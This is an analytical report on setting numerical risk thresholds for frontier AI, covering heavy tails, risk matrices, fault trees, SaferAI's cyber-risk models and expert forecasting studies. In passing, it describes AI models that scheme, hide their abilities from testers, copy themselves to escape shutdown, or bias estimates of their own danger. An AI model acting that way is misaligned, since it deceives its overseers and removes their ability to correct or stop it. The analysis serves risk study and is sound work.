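A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The standard example is a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m/x)^α,

where m is the smallest loss counted and α, the exponent, says how quickly large losses become rare. With α = 1, a loss ten times larger is ten times less likely. To find the average loss, one adds up the contributions from losses of every size. Each tenfold range of losses contributes 10^(1−α) times as much as the range below it.

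| Exponent α | Contribution of each tenfold range, compared with the one below | Chance that a record loss is more than ten times the old record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One tenth | 1% |
| 1 | The same | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% |

The contributions shrink when the exponent is 2, so the average is finite, but when the exponent is 1 or less they never shrink and the average is infinite. We can still calculate the average of past losses, but it keeps rising as more losses occur. With an exponent of 0.5, the average of 1,000 losses is typically about ten times the average of 100.

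Analysts can therefore learn little about the next loss from past ones. The largest loss so far is a poor guide to the worst possible loss, and the data may not even show whether the average is finite. If the true exponent is 1 and analysts have records of 50 losses, their 95% interval for the exponent would run from roughly 0.7 to 1.3, which is too wide to tell whether the average is finite. Frontier AI has no set of catastrophic losses from which to estimate an exponent.

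No event can kill more people than are alive. Capping deaths makes the average finite, but the average then depends largely on the ceiling chosen. If every event kills at least one person and the exponent is 0.5, the average is about 2,000 deaths with a ceiling of one million and about 179,000 with a ceiling of eight billion.

A heavy tail also affects whether a risk stays below the Dutch line. Suppose an activity has a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of killing ten or more people, 100 times below the limit, and a tail exponent of 1. Its chance of killing 1,000 or more people is then exactly at the limit, and its chance of killing 10,000 or more is ten times the limit. The activity would still pass an assessment that checked only up to 100 deaths.

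### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that people who must estimate from limited data how widely outcomes can vary should expect a heavy tail, even if the underlying process has a thin one. If each further loss of income also hurts more as people get poorer, a standard assumption in economics, then the expected harm can be infinite, and society should be willing to pay almost anything to reduce it. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

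A simplified example shows how it works. In one common formula for welfare, living on a tenth of today's income counts as about 10 units of harm, living on a hundredth as about 100, and so on. Suppose the chances of these outcomes are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, halving each time. The expected harm is then

0.1 + 0.5 + 2.5 + 12.5 + …,

which grows without limit. If each chance were 100 times smaller than the one before, the sum would settle at about 0.11.

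Weitzman accepted that nobody would pay an infinite amount, so the sum has to stop somewhere. But the total depends heavily on where it stops. In the example, the total is 3.1 after three terms and 15.6 after four, although the fourth outcome has only about a 1 in 800 chance of happening.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The tail must be heavy enough, and harm must grow without limit as income approaches zero. If harm has a limit, the expected harm is finite. He also thought the theorem's implications were too strong, since people do not give up most of their income to remove a tiny chance of an asteroid strike. In his own climate model, disaster happened only if several things went wrong together, including governments failing to respond as the danger became clear.

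Nordhaus seems right that no one can use an infinite expected loss to decide how much to spend. But a weaker version of Weitzman's point still holds, because an estimate of the average harm may depend mostly on an assumption about the worst case. A developer that reports an expected loss should therefore state the largest loss it included. A threshold on the chance of more than 1,000 deaths avoids this problem, since that chance is well defined even if the average loss is infinite.

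### Pricing disasters that nobody has seen

People have to think of an event before they can estimate its damage. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to do both for frontier AI. The method is meant to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb has called the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

Risk estimates for frontier AI can use a model from insurance that separates the number of events from the loss per event. Events arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, each causes a loss drawn from a second distribution with mean ξ, and the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. A scenario that happens once in 1,000 years and costs $50 billion therefore adds $50 million to the expected annual loss. The separation is useful because estimating frequency and estimating loss require different evidence. For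 example, a test of an AI model's safeguards may show how often attacks get through, but not how many people an attack would kill.

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. An agency writes a detailed story about an imagined disaster, and insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The agency combines these estimates with those from past events, publishes the result and writes another story.

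The United States already does part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta. To help underwriters estimate those losses, it specified the street corner, the time of day, the amount of explosive and the wind. For AI, the paper sketches a similarly specific scenario in which a terrorist uses a model's help to make a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars that 5,000 people ride.

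The paper's main result concerns an analyst who relies on past events and notices each imagined risk only some of the time. With a 20% chance of noticing the $50 million-a-year scenario, the analyst includes only $10 million a year for it on average, which is $40 million short. The analyst also understates how much losses could vary. Because the benchmark is the estimate made by the people who imagined the scenarios, not the true risk, the result shows that leaving out scenarios lowers an estimate but cannot confirm that the scenarios' probabilities are right.

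Carpenter and colleagues have not tested their method in practice. They allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that these average out to zero. If underwriters consistently overstated a loss tenfold, adding scenarios would make the estimate worse. To guard against this, Carpenter and colleagues propose keeping the storytellers and the underwriters separate, so that the underwriters can give a frightening but far-fetched story a very low probability. It is unknown whether underwriters would do so for AI, because they usually learn from claims and there are no claims for disasters of this kind.

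The model also requires the average loss to be finite, and a stronger mathematical assumption excludes power laws altogether. Carpenter and colleagues say that related models can handle more extreme losses, but their own estimate relies on multiplying by an average. The model assumes that one event doesn't make the next more likely, though Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may come in series after someone finds a new weakness. They also acknowledge that a misaligned AI might choose exactly the harms nobody had imagined.

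For a risk threshold, the underwriters' separate answers may be more useful than the combined figure. Each scenario comes with a probability and a loss, so a developer could use the scenarios to draw an F-N curve. Each scenario would have to represent a class of similar events, because an event as specific as a bomb on one named corner at 11 a.m. is almost impossible. The classes would also have to not overlap.

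### How risk matrices can mislead

Many organisations avoid numbers by using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands on one axis and severity bands on the other. Each cell has a rating such as "low" or "high". The EU Code of Practice accepts a pair of such labels. In 2008 the risk analyst Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

A risk matrix might have two bands on each axis, with a yearly chance above 50% and a toll above 500 deaths each counted as high. It would rate a risk "low" if neither the chance nor the toll is high, "medium" if one is, and "high" if both are.

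| Risk | Chance per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 600 | 90 | Medium |
| B | 35% | 400 | 140 | Low |

The matrix ranks A above B, although B has over 50% more expected deaths. Aversion to large accidents doesn't justify this ranking, because B still scores slightly higher if one squares the deaths before multiplying by the probability, as the Dutch line implies.

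The error can affect a whole set of risks. In both A and B, the chance in percent plus a tenth of the deaths equals 75. Among all risks with that property, those the matrix rates "medium" have fewer than 125 expected deaths, and those it rates "low" have 125 or more. The matrix gets every comparison between the two groups wrong, while tossing a coin would get about half right. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that this can happen when likelihood falls as severity rises, which it says is quite common. AI risks seem to fit this pattern, since small frauds are far more frequent than catastrophes. A matrix does better when the likelier risks are also more severe.

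Like a single severity cut-off, the top band of a risk matrix treats very different death tolls alike. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that matrices remain established in many industries despite more than a decade of such criticism. They are quick to use, but TU Delft observes that, unlike an F-N curve, they generally do not add up the risks from several possible events. An AI developer with twenty "low" risks could not tell from a matrix whether the total risk was acceptable.

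### What counts as severe harm

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It did not define "severe harm" there, but had elsewhere described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide which harms qualify.

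*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) defines a severe incident as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The outside reviewers supplied this definition because they could not assess the company's claim without one. They thought the company should state what scale of harm it meant until society agreed on a definition.

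Their financial figure matches the one in the American state laws, but their lowest death toll is twice as high. Because they give a range of 100 to 1,000 deaths, it is also unclear whether an incident with 300 deaths would qualify.

The definition of severe harm affected which evidence was relevant. DeepMind had argued that an AI would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. The reviewers countered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The outage is a good counterexample if severe harm starts at $1 billion, but a much weaker one if the harm must significantly affect humanity. The reviewers also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software error, but that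 is less than half their own $1 billion cut-off.

### Irreversible loss of control

Death counts and dollar losses measure damage that has already happened. Suppose an AI system copies itself to computers around the world and nobody can shut it down. On the first day it may have killed no one and destroyed nothing. Under the state laws, its escape would count as a catastrophe only once it had caused enough casualties or damage.

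The number of deaths when people lose control of an AI system doesn't reflect their lost ability to stop further harm. Suppose the system then causes an average of 10,000 deaths a year. If people regain control after one year, the total is 10,000. If they never do, it reaches 500,000 after fifty years. Under a threshold that counts deaths over twelve months, both cases would total 10,000.

People can also learn from a disaster they survive, as operators of British fuel depots did when they adopted better methods after Buncefield. If people permanently lost control of AI, they couldn't apply the lesson. That would also undercut part of Nordhaus's reply to Weitzman, which relied on a model in which governments helped avert disaster by noticing the danger and changing course.

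Other harms are hard to count because they may not come from a single incident with a death toll. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes damage to human rights, greater inequality and unwelcome changes to social norms among the risks that society should not tolerate. Some of these could build up gradually and be difficult to reverse.

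One solution is to give loss of control its own limit and measure its severity by how long it lasts. For example, a developer might promise that the yearly chance of being unable to shut down or correct one of its models for more than 30 days will stay below 1 in 100,000 (both numbers are invented). The Hugging Face attack, which lasted three days, would rank low on this scale. The developer could test part of its claim with shutdown drills. It could not observe that a loss of control was permanent, so it would have to argue about permanence based on how the system could resist attempts to regain control.

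A regulator can either convert permanent loss of control into an equivalent number of deaths or set a separate limit on its probability. The equivalent number would depend mostly on how much weight one gives to future generations, and people disagree widely about that. A separate limit lets the regulator add up the deaths from other risks without settling that question, but the regulator must still decide how unlikely permanent loss of control has to be.

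## Estimates built from scenarios and expert judgement

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated how often an American nuclear plant would have an accident bad enough to kill people nearby. No American plant had had such an accident, so the engineers had none to count. They broke the accident down into smaller failures, such as a pump not starting, estimated the probability of each and combined the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, describes the study as the first large-scale use of two techniques called fault trees and event trees.

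Researchers now use the same approach for AI. They have few records for the individual steps, so they fill the gaps with expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists.

### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree works forwards from an event that starts an accident. In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 plant-years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building then leaks one time in ten. The chance of a release is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in a million per plant-year. Other branches give the chances of milder outcomes, such as 9 in a million for failed cooling without a leak. Layer-of-protection analysis, the method fuel depots use, in effect follows only the worst branch of an event tree.

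A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. A cooling system, for example, might fail if both of its pumps fail or if their shared power supply fails. An AND gate joins the two pump failures. If each pump independently fails 5% of the time, both fail 0.25% of the time. An OR gate then adds the power supply. If that fails 0.75% of the time, cooling fails with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0025) × (1 − 0.0075), or about 1%, which is the figure used in the event tree.

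The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

Both kinds of tree require a nearly complete list of the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable for machines made of well-understood parts, but poorly suited to language models, which people use in countless settings and whose errors can look like correct answers.

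### SaferAI's six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) sets out a way to turn AI test scores into estimates of harm. The SaferAI team developed the method on cyberattacks and published the results in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

The analysts first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, from which they keep a handful that are realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI. This favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent that spreads a worm through self-driving cars. Murray and colleagues accept that bias in estimates for the next twelve months because they expect new kinds of attack to be a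 small part of the total in that period.

They then split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Multiplying these gives the expected damage per year. The chance that an attempt succeeds is calculated by multiplying the chances of success at each step, such as breaking into a network, moving through it and encrypting the files. The team took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. Narrow steps are easier to match to a test of an AI model, but experts who estimate them may each imagine a different attack, so the combined figure may not match any attack they had in mind.

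The third step is to estimate a baseline, which is the risk if attackers had no useful AI. The team used police reports, security companies' statistics and past cases, and asked a specialist to review each model. To test whether reviewers would notice errors, the team secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it tested only one person, and a reviewer can notice a false figure only if he knows roughly what the true one is.

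The next step is to choose an indicator of what an AI model can do. The analysts used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Analysts can rank the Cybench puzzles by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. Neither test covers social engineering (tricking people into giving access), although several of the scenarios depend on it.

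The fifth step links the indicator to the factors. Experts estimate how likely a criminal group using an AI model is to complete a given step in the scenario, if a particular task is the hardest the model can solve. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. An expert might say 20% without AI, 25% for a model that solves only the easiest task and 50% for one that solves the hardest. These estimates form a curve, so anyone can use a new model's test score to find the matching probability without asking the experts again.

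Finally, a computer combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values at random many times. One draw might give 50 groups, 4 attempts each, a 5% chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, for a total of $2 million a year. Another might give 80 groups, 6 attempts, 8% and $400,000, or about $15 million. After thousands of draws, the share of totals above a limit shows how confident the experts should be, given their answers, that the expected damage exceeds that limit.

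Being 90% confident that *expected* damage exceeds $1 billion a year is different from expecting $1 billion of damage in nine years out of ten. If the only damage came from one $100 billion attack every fifty years, expected damage would be $2 billion a year, but most years would see none. The experts state their uncertainty about the average, and Murray and colleagues warn that the method therefore probably underestimates risks with heavy tails, which they would model separately.

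To apply a risk threshold, analysts would have to decide what share of the total risk each scenario represents. If ransomware against small firms accounted for a tenth of all the harm the threshold covers, the estimated risk from that scenario could be no more than a tenth of the threshold. Nobody has measured such shares for AI.

### Nine models of cyberattack

The companion report covers nine scenarios. It grades attackers on a scale devised at the research organisation RAND, from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states). "2025 AI" means a system that could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, the best results when the team ran its simulations in October 2025.

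| Scenario | Attackers | Expected damage with 2025 AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and fraudulent business emails | 1 | Higher, with the largest rise |
| Data theft with stolen passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Breaking into networks to sell the access | 2 | Higher |
| Flooding websites with traffic | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, small firms | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, large firms | 3 | Lower |
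| Sabotage, small infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| State espionage | 5 | Lower |

The models gave significantly higher totals for an AI that could solve every task in both tests than for 2025 AI. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios, and neither amateurs nor professionals consistently benefited more from AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The capability settings are also a year old, so a current estimate would have to start from a higher level of AI capability.

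The team approached 43 human specialists, and nine of them estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware against small firms. That scenario has ten factors, and with five levels of difficulty, an expert may have to give 50 estimates twice. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play the part of experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

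The two "lower" results may partly be an artefact of this substitution. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but they also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For many factors, the simulation calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. To use invented figures, a baseline with a lowest value of 10 attackers, a best guess of 20 and a highest value of 90 has an average of 30. A simulated expert who answers 15, 22 and 30 has raised the best guess by a tenth, but the average falls to about 22, so AI would appear to have reduced the number of attackers by about a quarter.

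Real cases can improve estimates of some factors more than others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. This case shows how many attempts one person can now make, but it is little help in estimating how many people will try, because investigators learn mainly about attackers who were noticed.

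### How uncertainty multiplies

Each factor in such a model may be several times too high or too low, and the uncertainty of the product depends on whether the errors are related. For example, a model might multiply five lognormal factors (ones whose logarithms follow a bell curve), each with a 90% range that spans one power of ten, so that the top is ten times the bottom.

If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The width for the product is then √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √5, or about 2.24, so the top of the range is 10^2.24, or about 170 times the bottom. If all five estimates are too high or too low together, the widths add up to 5, and the top of the range is 100,000 times the bottom.

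| Factors, each uncertain tenfold | Errors independent | Each pair correlated at 0.5 | Errors fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26-fold | 54-fold | 100-fold |
| 5 | 170-fold | 7,500-fold | 100,000-fold |
| 10 | 1,450-fold | 26 million-fold | 10 billion-fold |

Whether a model passes can depend on whether the errors in the five factors are independent or correlated. If the best estimate of the risk is 1 in 100,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000, the chance that the true risk exceeds the limit is 7% with independent errors and about 26% with fully correlated errors.

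For AI, the errors are probably related. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at hiding it too. An analyst who underestimates one ability will therefore tend to underestimate the other. Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do, or the model may hide its abilities. Either would make every step in every scenario look harder than it is. Murray and colleagues expect that this source of error would outweigh all the others if analysts included it.

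The simulation preserves some correlations, because each draw takes all its values from the same expert, so an expert's general pessimism carries through every factor. But it leaves out others, such as the likelihood that more people will attack once attacks succeed more often. Estimating all the links is hard, because five factors have ten pairs and ten factors have 45. Adding detail to a model can therefore make it look more precise while introducing more guesses.

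### Bayesian networks and risk bands

A Bayesian network represents such links directly in a diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of its probabilities given its causes. Suppose one attacker in ten is an expert (the numbers are again invented). Experts break in 80% of the time and, once in, escape detection 70% of the time. For amateurs the figures are 10% and 5%.

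Across all attackers, the chance of breaking in is 17% and the chance of escaping detection is 11.5%. The chance of doing both is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 6%, rather than the 2% found by multiplying 17% by 11.5%. If we learn that an attacker has broken in, the network raises the chance that they are an expert from 10% to 47%, and the chance that they will escape detection from 11.5% to 36%.

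SaferAI uses a simple Bayesian network to combine its steps. In their paper on cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues propose fuller networks for setting thresholds, which include defences as well as attackers, and work through phishing as an example. A government or company could act when the network's final probability passes a fixed level, for instance by pausing a release or ordering an audit. Building such a network would force companies to replace vague wording. The AI company Magic's threshold, for example, includes a talented computer science undergraduate having a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million of computing. A network could include the student, the time and the budget as stated, but someone would have to replace "substantial chance" with a probability.

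The tables double in size with each added yes-or-no cause, so an effect with five causes needs 32 probabilities and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it can't show defenders responding to attackers who then change their methods. One could draw a new network for each month, but this would mean guessing many more numbers.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors for less precision. Assessors work through a taxonomy of a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than picking a few scenarios. They trace paths from the system to possible harms and from harms back to the system, then place each risk in a likelihood band that spans one or more powers of ten. The formula multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists,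 the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if it is misused.

Multiplying probabilities of 90%, 1% and 0.1% would give 9 in a million. If each probability were uncertain by a factor of 10 and the errors were independent, the product would be uncertain by a factor of about 54, which is too wide for even a tenfold band. Bands prevent assessors from claiming more accuracy than they have, but a risk near the edge of a band can fall on either side of a threshold.

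The systematic search makes assessors less likely to overlook a danger, though Murray and colleagues object that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. A developer could use the search to list scenarios and SaferAI's method to estimate the risk from the most serious ones. To choose between safeguards, the developer would need to know which steps each one blocks, which it cannot learn from a single band for the whole risk.

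### Asking experts and scoring their answers

In SaferAI's study, each expert first gave estimates alone. The group then discussed them online, with skilled forecasters questioning the reasoning, and each expert privately gave a second set. This procedure, called the IDEA protocol (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), lets people share information without pressing them to agree.

For every quantity, the experts gave four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the lowest and highest. Researchers can test how well experts set such ranges by asking them questions with known answers. If someone gives twenty ranges with 80% confidence, about sixteen should contain the true value. An expert with only nine correct ranges is overconfident, and analysts can widen that person's ranges or give them less weight.

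SaferAI's questions had no known answers, so it could not score the experts on accuracy and gave them equal weight. As a weaker check, it measured how closely the width of each expert's ranges followed their distance from the group's average, since an expert far from the average ought to be less certain. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group. One expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Another's estimate for attacks with AI was a third of the no-AI baseline, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the baseline.

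How analysts combine experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. If eight experts say 0.01% and the ninth says 9%, the median is 0.01% and the average is about 1%. SaferAI's random draws give an average, while many surveys report a median. A company with a limit of 0.1% would be within it using the median but over it using the average, so whoever sets a threshold should specify which to use.

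The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. On average, forecasters get their best score by stating the probability they believe.

The Brier score barely distinguishes accurate forecasts of rare events from inaccurate ones. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 1% has an expected score of 0.00990, and a forecast of 0.1% has an expected score of 0.00998. The second forecast is too low by a factor of ten, but its expected score is less than 1% worse.

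Counting events is also slow. Suppose two forecasters assess the same 300 independent questions, and one gives each event a 1% chance while the other gives it 0.1%. The first expects three events and the second expects 0.3. If nothing happens, the first forecaster is probably wrong, because events with a 1% chance would all fail to occur only 5% of the time. But exactly one event would not settle who is right, since that result has a 15% chance under the first forecast and 22% under the second. Keeping the chance of picking the wrong forecaster below 5%, whichever one is right, takes about 630 questions.

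A forecast of whether an AI catastrophe will happen this year can be checked against only one outcome a year, which is too few to judge a forecaster's accuracy. Forecasters would have to show their accuracy on hundreds of other unlikely events, and that skill may not carry over to engineered pandemics or runaway AI.

### What the forecasting studies found

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The specialists' median estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

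Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030. The institute checked with the group that runs the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already reached it. The condition in the 1.5% estimate had therefore been met before the study came out.

Before the news, a specialist might have given the capability a 10% chance of existing in a particular year. If the risk is 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% without it, the overall risk for that year would be 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.3%, or 0.42%. Learning that the capability exists more than triples this estimate, to 1.5%, although nobody has learned anything new about terrorists or pathogens. One test result would therefore move a company with a 1% limit from well below that limit to above it.

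One could also conclude the opposite, that the 1.5% is too high. If a model passes the test years early and no wave of attacks follows, passing it may be weaker evidence of the ability to make weapons than the specialists assumed. The survey was taken before the result, so to settle this the institute would have to ask the same people again, now that they know the test was easier for AI than they thought.

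In an earlier tournament, in 2022, the institute asked participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3%, and the median superforecaster said 0.38%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to close the gap.

By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved, and the institute compared the two groups. They were about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. For example, AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%.

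The errors seem to have continued. In 2026 the institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

### Does accuracy about AI progress carry over to catastrophe?

On the mathematics question alone, the result favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, a factor of nearly four. Someone who had trusted both groups equally, and who treated this as a fair test of their judgement about extinction, would now give the experts 79% of the weight. This would raise the combined estimate from about 1.7% to 2.4%.

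That treatment is hard to justify. An estimate of catastrophe has at least two parts: the chance that AI gains a dangerous ability, and the chance that disaster follows if it does. Mathematics contests and other tests of AI are relevant to the first. The second depends on attackers, defences, governments and how AI systems behave, and a forecaster can be right about the speed of progress but wrong about all of these. It is also a mistake to multiply the evidence from several AI tests as though they were independent, because a forecaster who misjudges the general pace of progress will be wrong about most of them.

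The tournament gives little reason to expect that people who are accurate on short-term questions will also be accurate about extinction risk. Two groups with similar overall records gave extinction probabilities that differed by a factor of eight, and the institute found no clear relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their risk estimates. With only a few dozen resolved questions, however, it could have missed a weak one.

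Forecasters' track records can still help correct the part of a risk estimate that depends on when dangerous AI will arrive. If a group has repeatedly expected AI abilities years too late, an analyst should shift its dates earlier before using them. Anyone who gave a low risk mainly because they thought dangerous AI was far away should then raise their estimate. Someone who expected capable AI soon but thought it would be easy to control has no reason to change theirs based on this evidence.

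This is a reason for developers to ask experts for conditional estimates, such as the risk if a model reaches a certain test score. Developers can then test whether a model has reached that score, so the estimate doesn't depend on a correct forecast of AI progress. The estimate of risk at that score is still a judgement, and no record of past forecasts directly supports it.

### Simulated experts

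Because specialists are scarce and take time to consult, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the same questions in the role of five security professionals. For ransomware against small firms, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the specialists' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and the specialists' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large as Claude's.

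The simulated experts also estimated a smaller effect for some harder tasks than for easier ones. Under the instructions, an AI able to solve a harder task could also solve the easier ones, so its effect should have been at least as large. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates may have reflected how relevant each task was to the attack, or that their own ranking of the tasks may have been wrong. They add that the humans may have given steadily rising answers because they saw all the tasks together.

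Close agreement among simulated experts is weak evidence that their estimate is accurate. Averaging estimates from five people typically cuts the error by more than half if their errors are independent. Five experts simulated by the same model are likely to make similar errors because they share its training. If those errors had a correlation of 0.9 (an invented figure), averaging would reduce the error by only about 4%.

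The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues raises a further problem of circularity, because an AI system would be estimating the danger of systems built like itself. A capable model that recognised the purpose of the questions might even have a reason to give low estimates. Officials may also distrust even an accurate figure if no human expert endorses it. Simulated experts seem most useful for finding which of a thousand estimates affect the result, so that the few available human experts can concentrate on those. They should not supply the final number for a threshold until researchers have compared their estimates with real outcomes in similar fields.

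### Checking a model without a disaster

An AI risk model cannot be compared with past catastrophes the way an insurer compares a flood model with records of floods, because no AI catastrophe has happened. The workshop's participants did not agree on what would count as enough validation without such records, but they identified several partial checks.

One way to check a model built from expert estimates is to vary its inputs. If changing an uncertain factor tenfold hardly affects the result, an error in that factor matters little. If the change moves the result across the threshold, that factor is the one to study next. Another check is whether the ranking of the most important factors stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A model can pass both checks and still be wrong, since neither compares it with anything outside the model.

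Experiments can test individual steps. If a model implies that AI raises a novice's chance of completing one stage of an attack from 10% to 30%, researchers could give the task to two groups, one with AI and one without. About 60 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of that size. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before such studies. One of their models also predicts a substantial rise in attacks per ransomware group once AI masters BountyBench. Security companies should be able to see that rise in their data. If no rise came, the model would need revision, but it would be hard to identify the reason because attackers, defences and AI would all have changed in the meantime.

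The workshop's participants also favoured building several models of the same risk with different structures. If two models give different estimates of the total damage but both rank one safeguard above another, a developer can use the ranking. Similar estimates of the total are weaker evidence when the numbers in both models come from the same experts.

How good a risk model has to be depends on its use. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues say that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because any set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong. A lower bound can show that a risk exceeds a threshold, but showing that the risk is below the threshold requires an upper bound. Even the lower bound holds only if the risk from the included scenarios is not overestimated.

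The participants wanted developers to record the assumptions behind each number and the evidence for them, and to update a model whenever that evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. In the biorisk survey, for example, specialists gave an estimate for AI that could match expert virologists, which they treated as a future possibility. One round of testing then found that current AI could do this, so the estimate applied to the present.

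## Arguing that the risk is below a number

An upper bound on risk holds only if the argument for it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much the chance of a hidden flaw should raise an estimate of a very unlikely disaster. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's reasoning is correct. The full probability is

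P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed).

If 1 in 1,000 reports this careful contains a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a one in a million risk of catastrophe. A report that calculates a risk of one in a billion therefore supports a claim of only about one in a million, which is a thousand times higher. Refining the calculation to get one in a trillion would hardly change that.

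The last column below uses less favourable numbers, invented for illustration, which may be closer to the state of AI safety arguments.

| Probability in the report | With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and 1 in 1,000 harm if flawed | With a 1 in 10 chance of a flaw, and 1 in 100 harm if flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,900 | About 1 in 920 |
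| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 1,000 |

Argument error hardly affects a moderate risk estimate, but it limits how low an estimate can go. In the last column the minimum is 1 in 1,000, so even a very favourable calculation could not show that the risk meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. The developer would have to make the argument more reliable or show that a flaw in it would do less harm.

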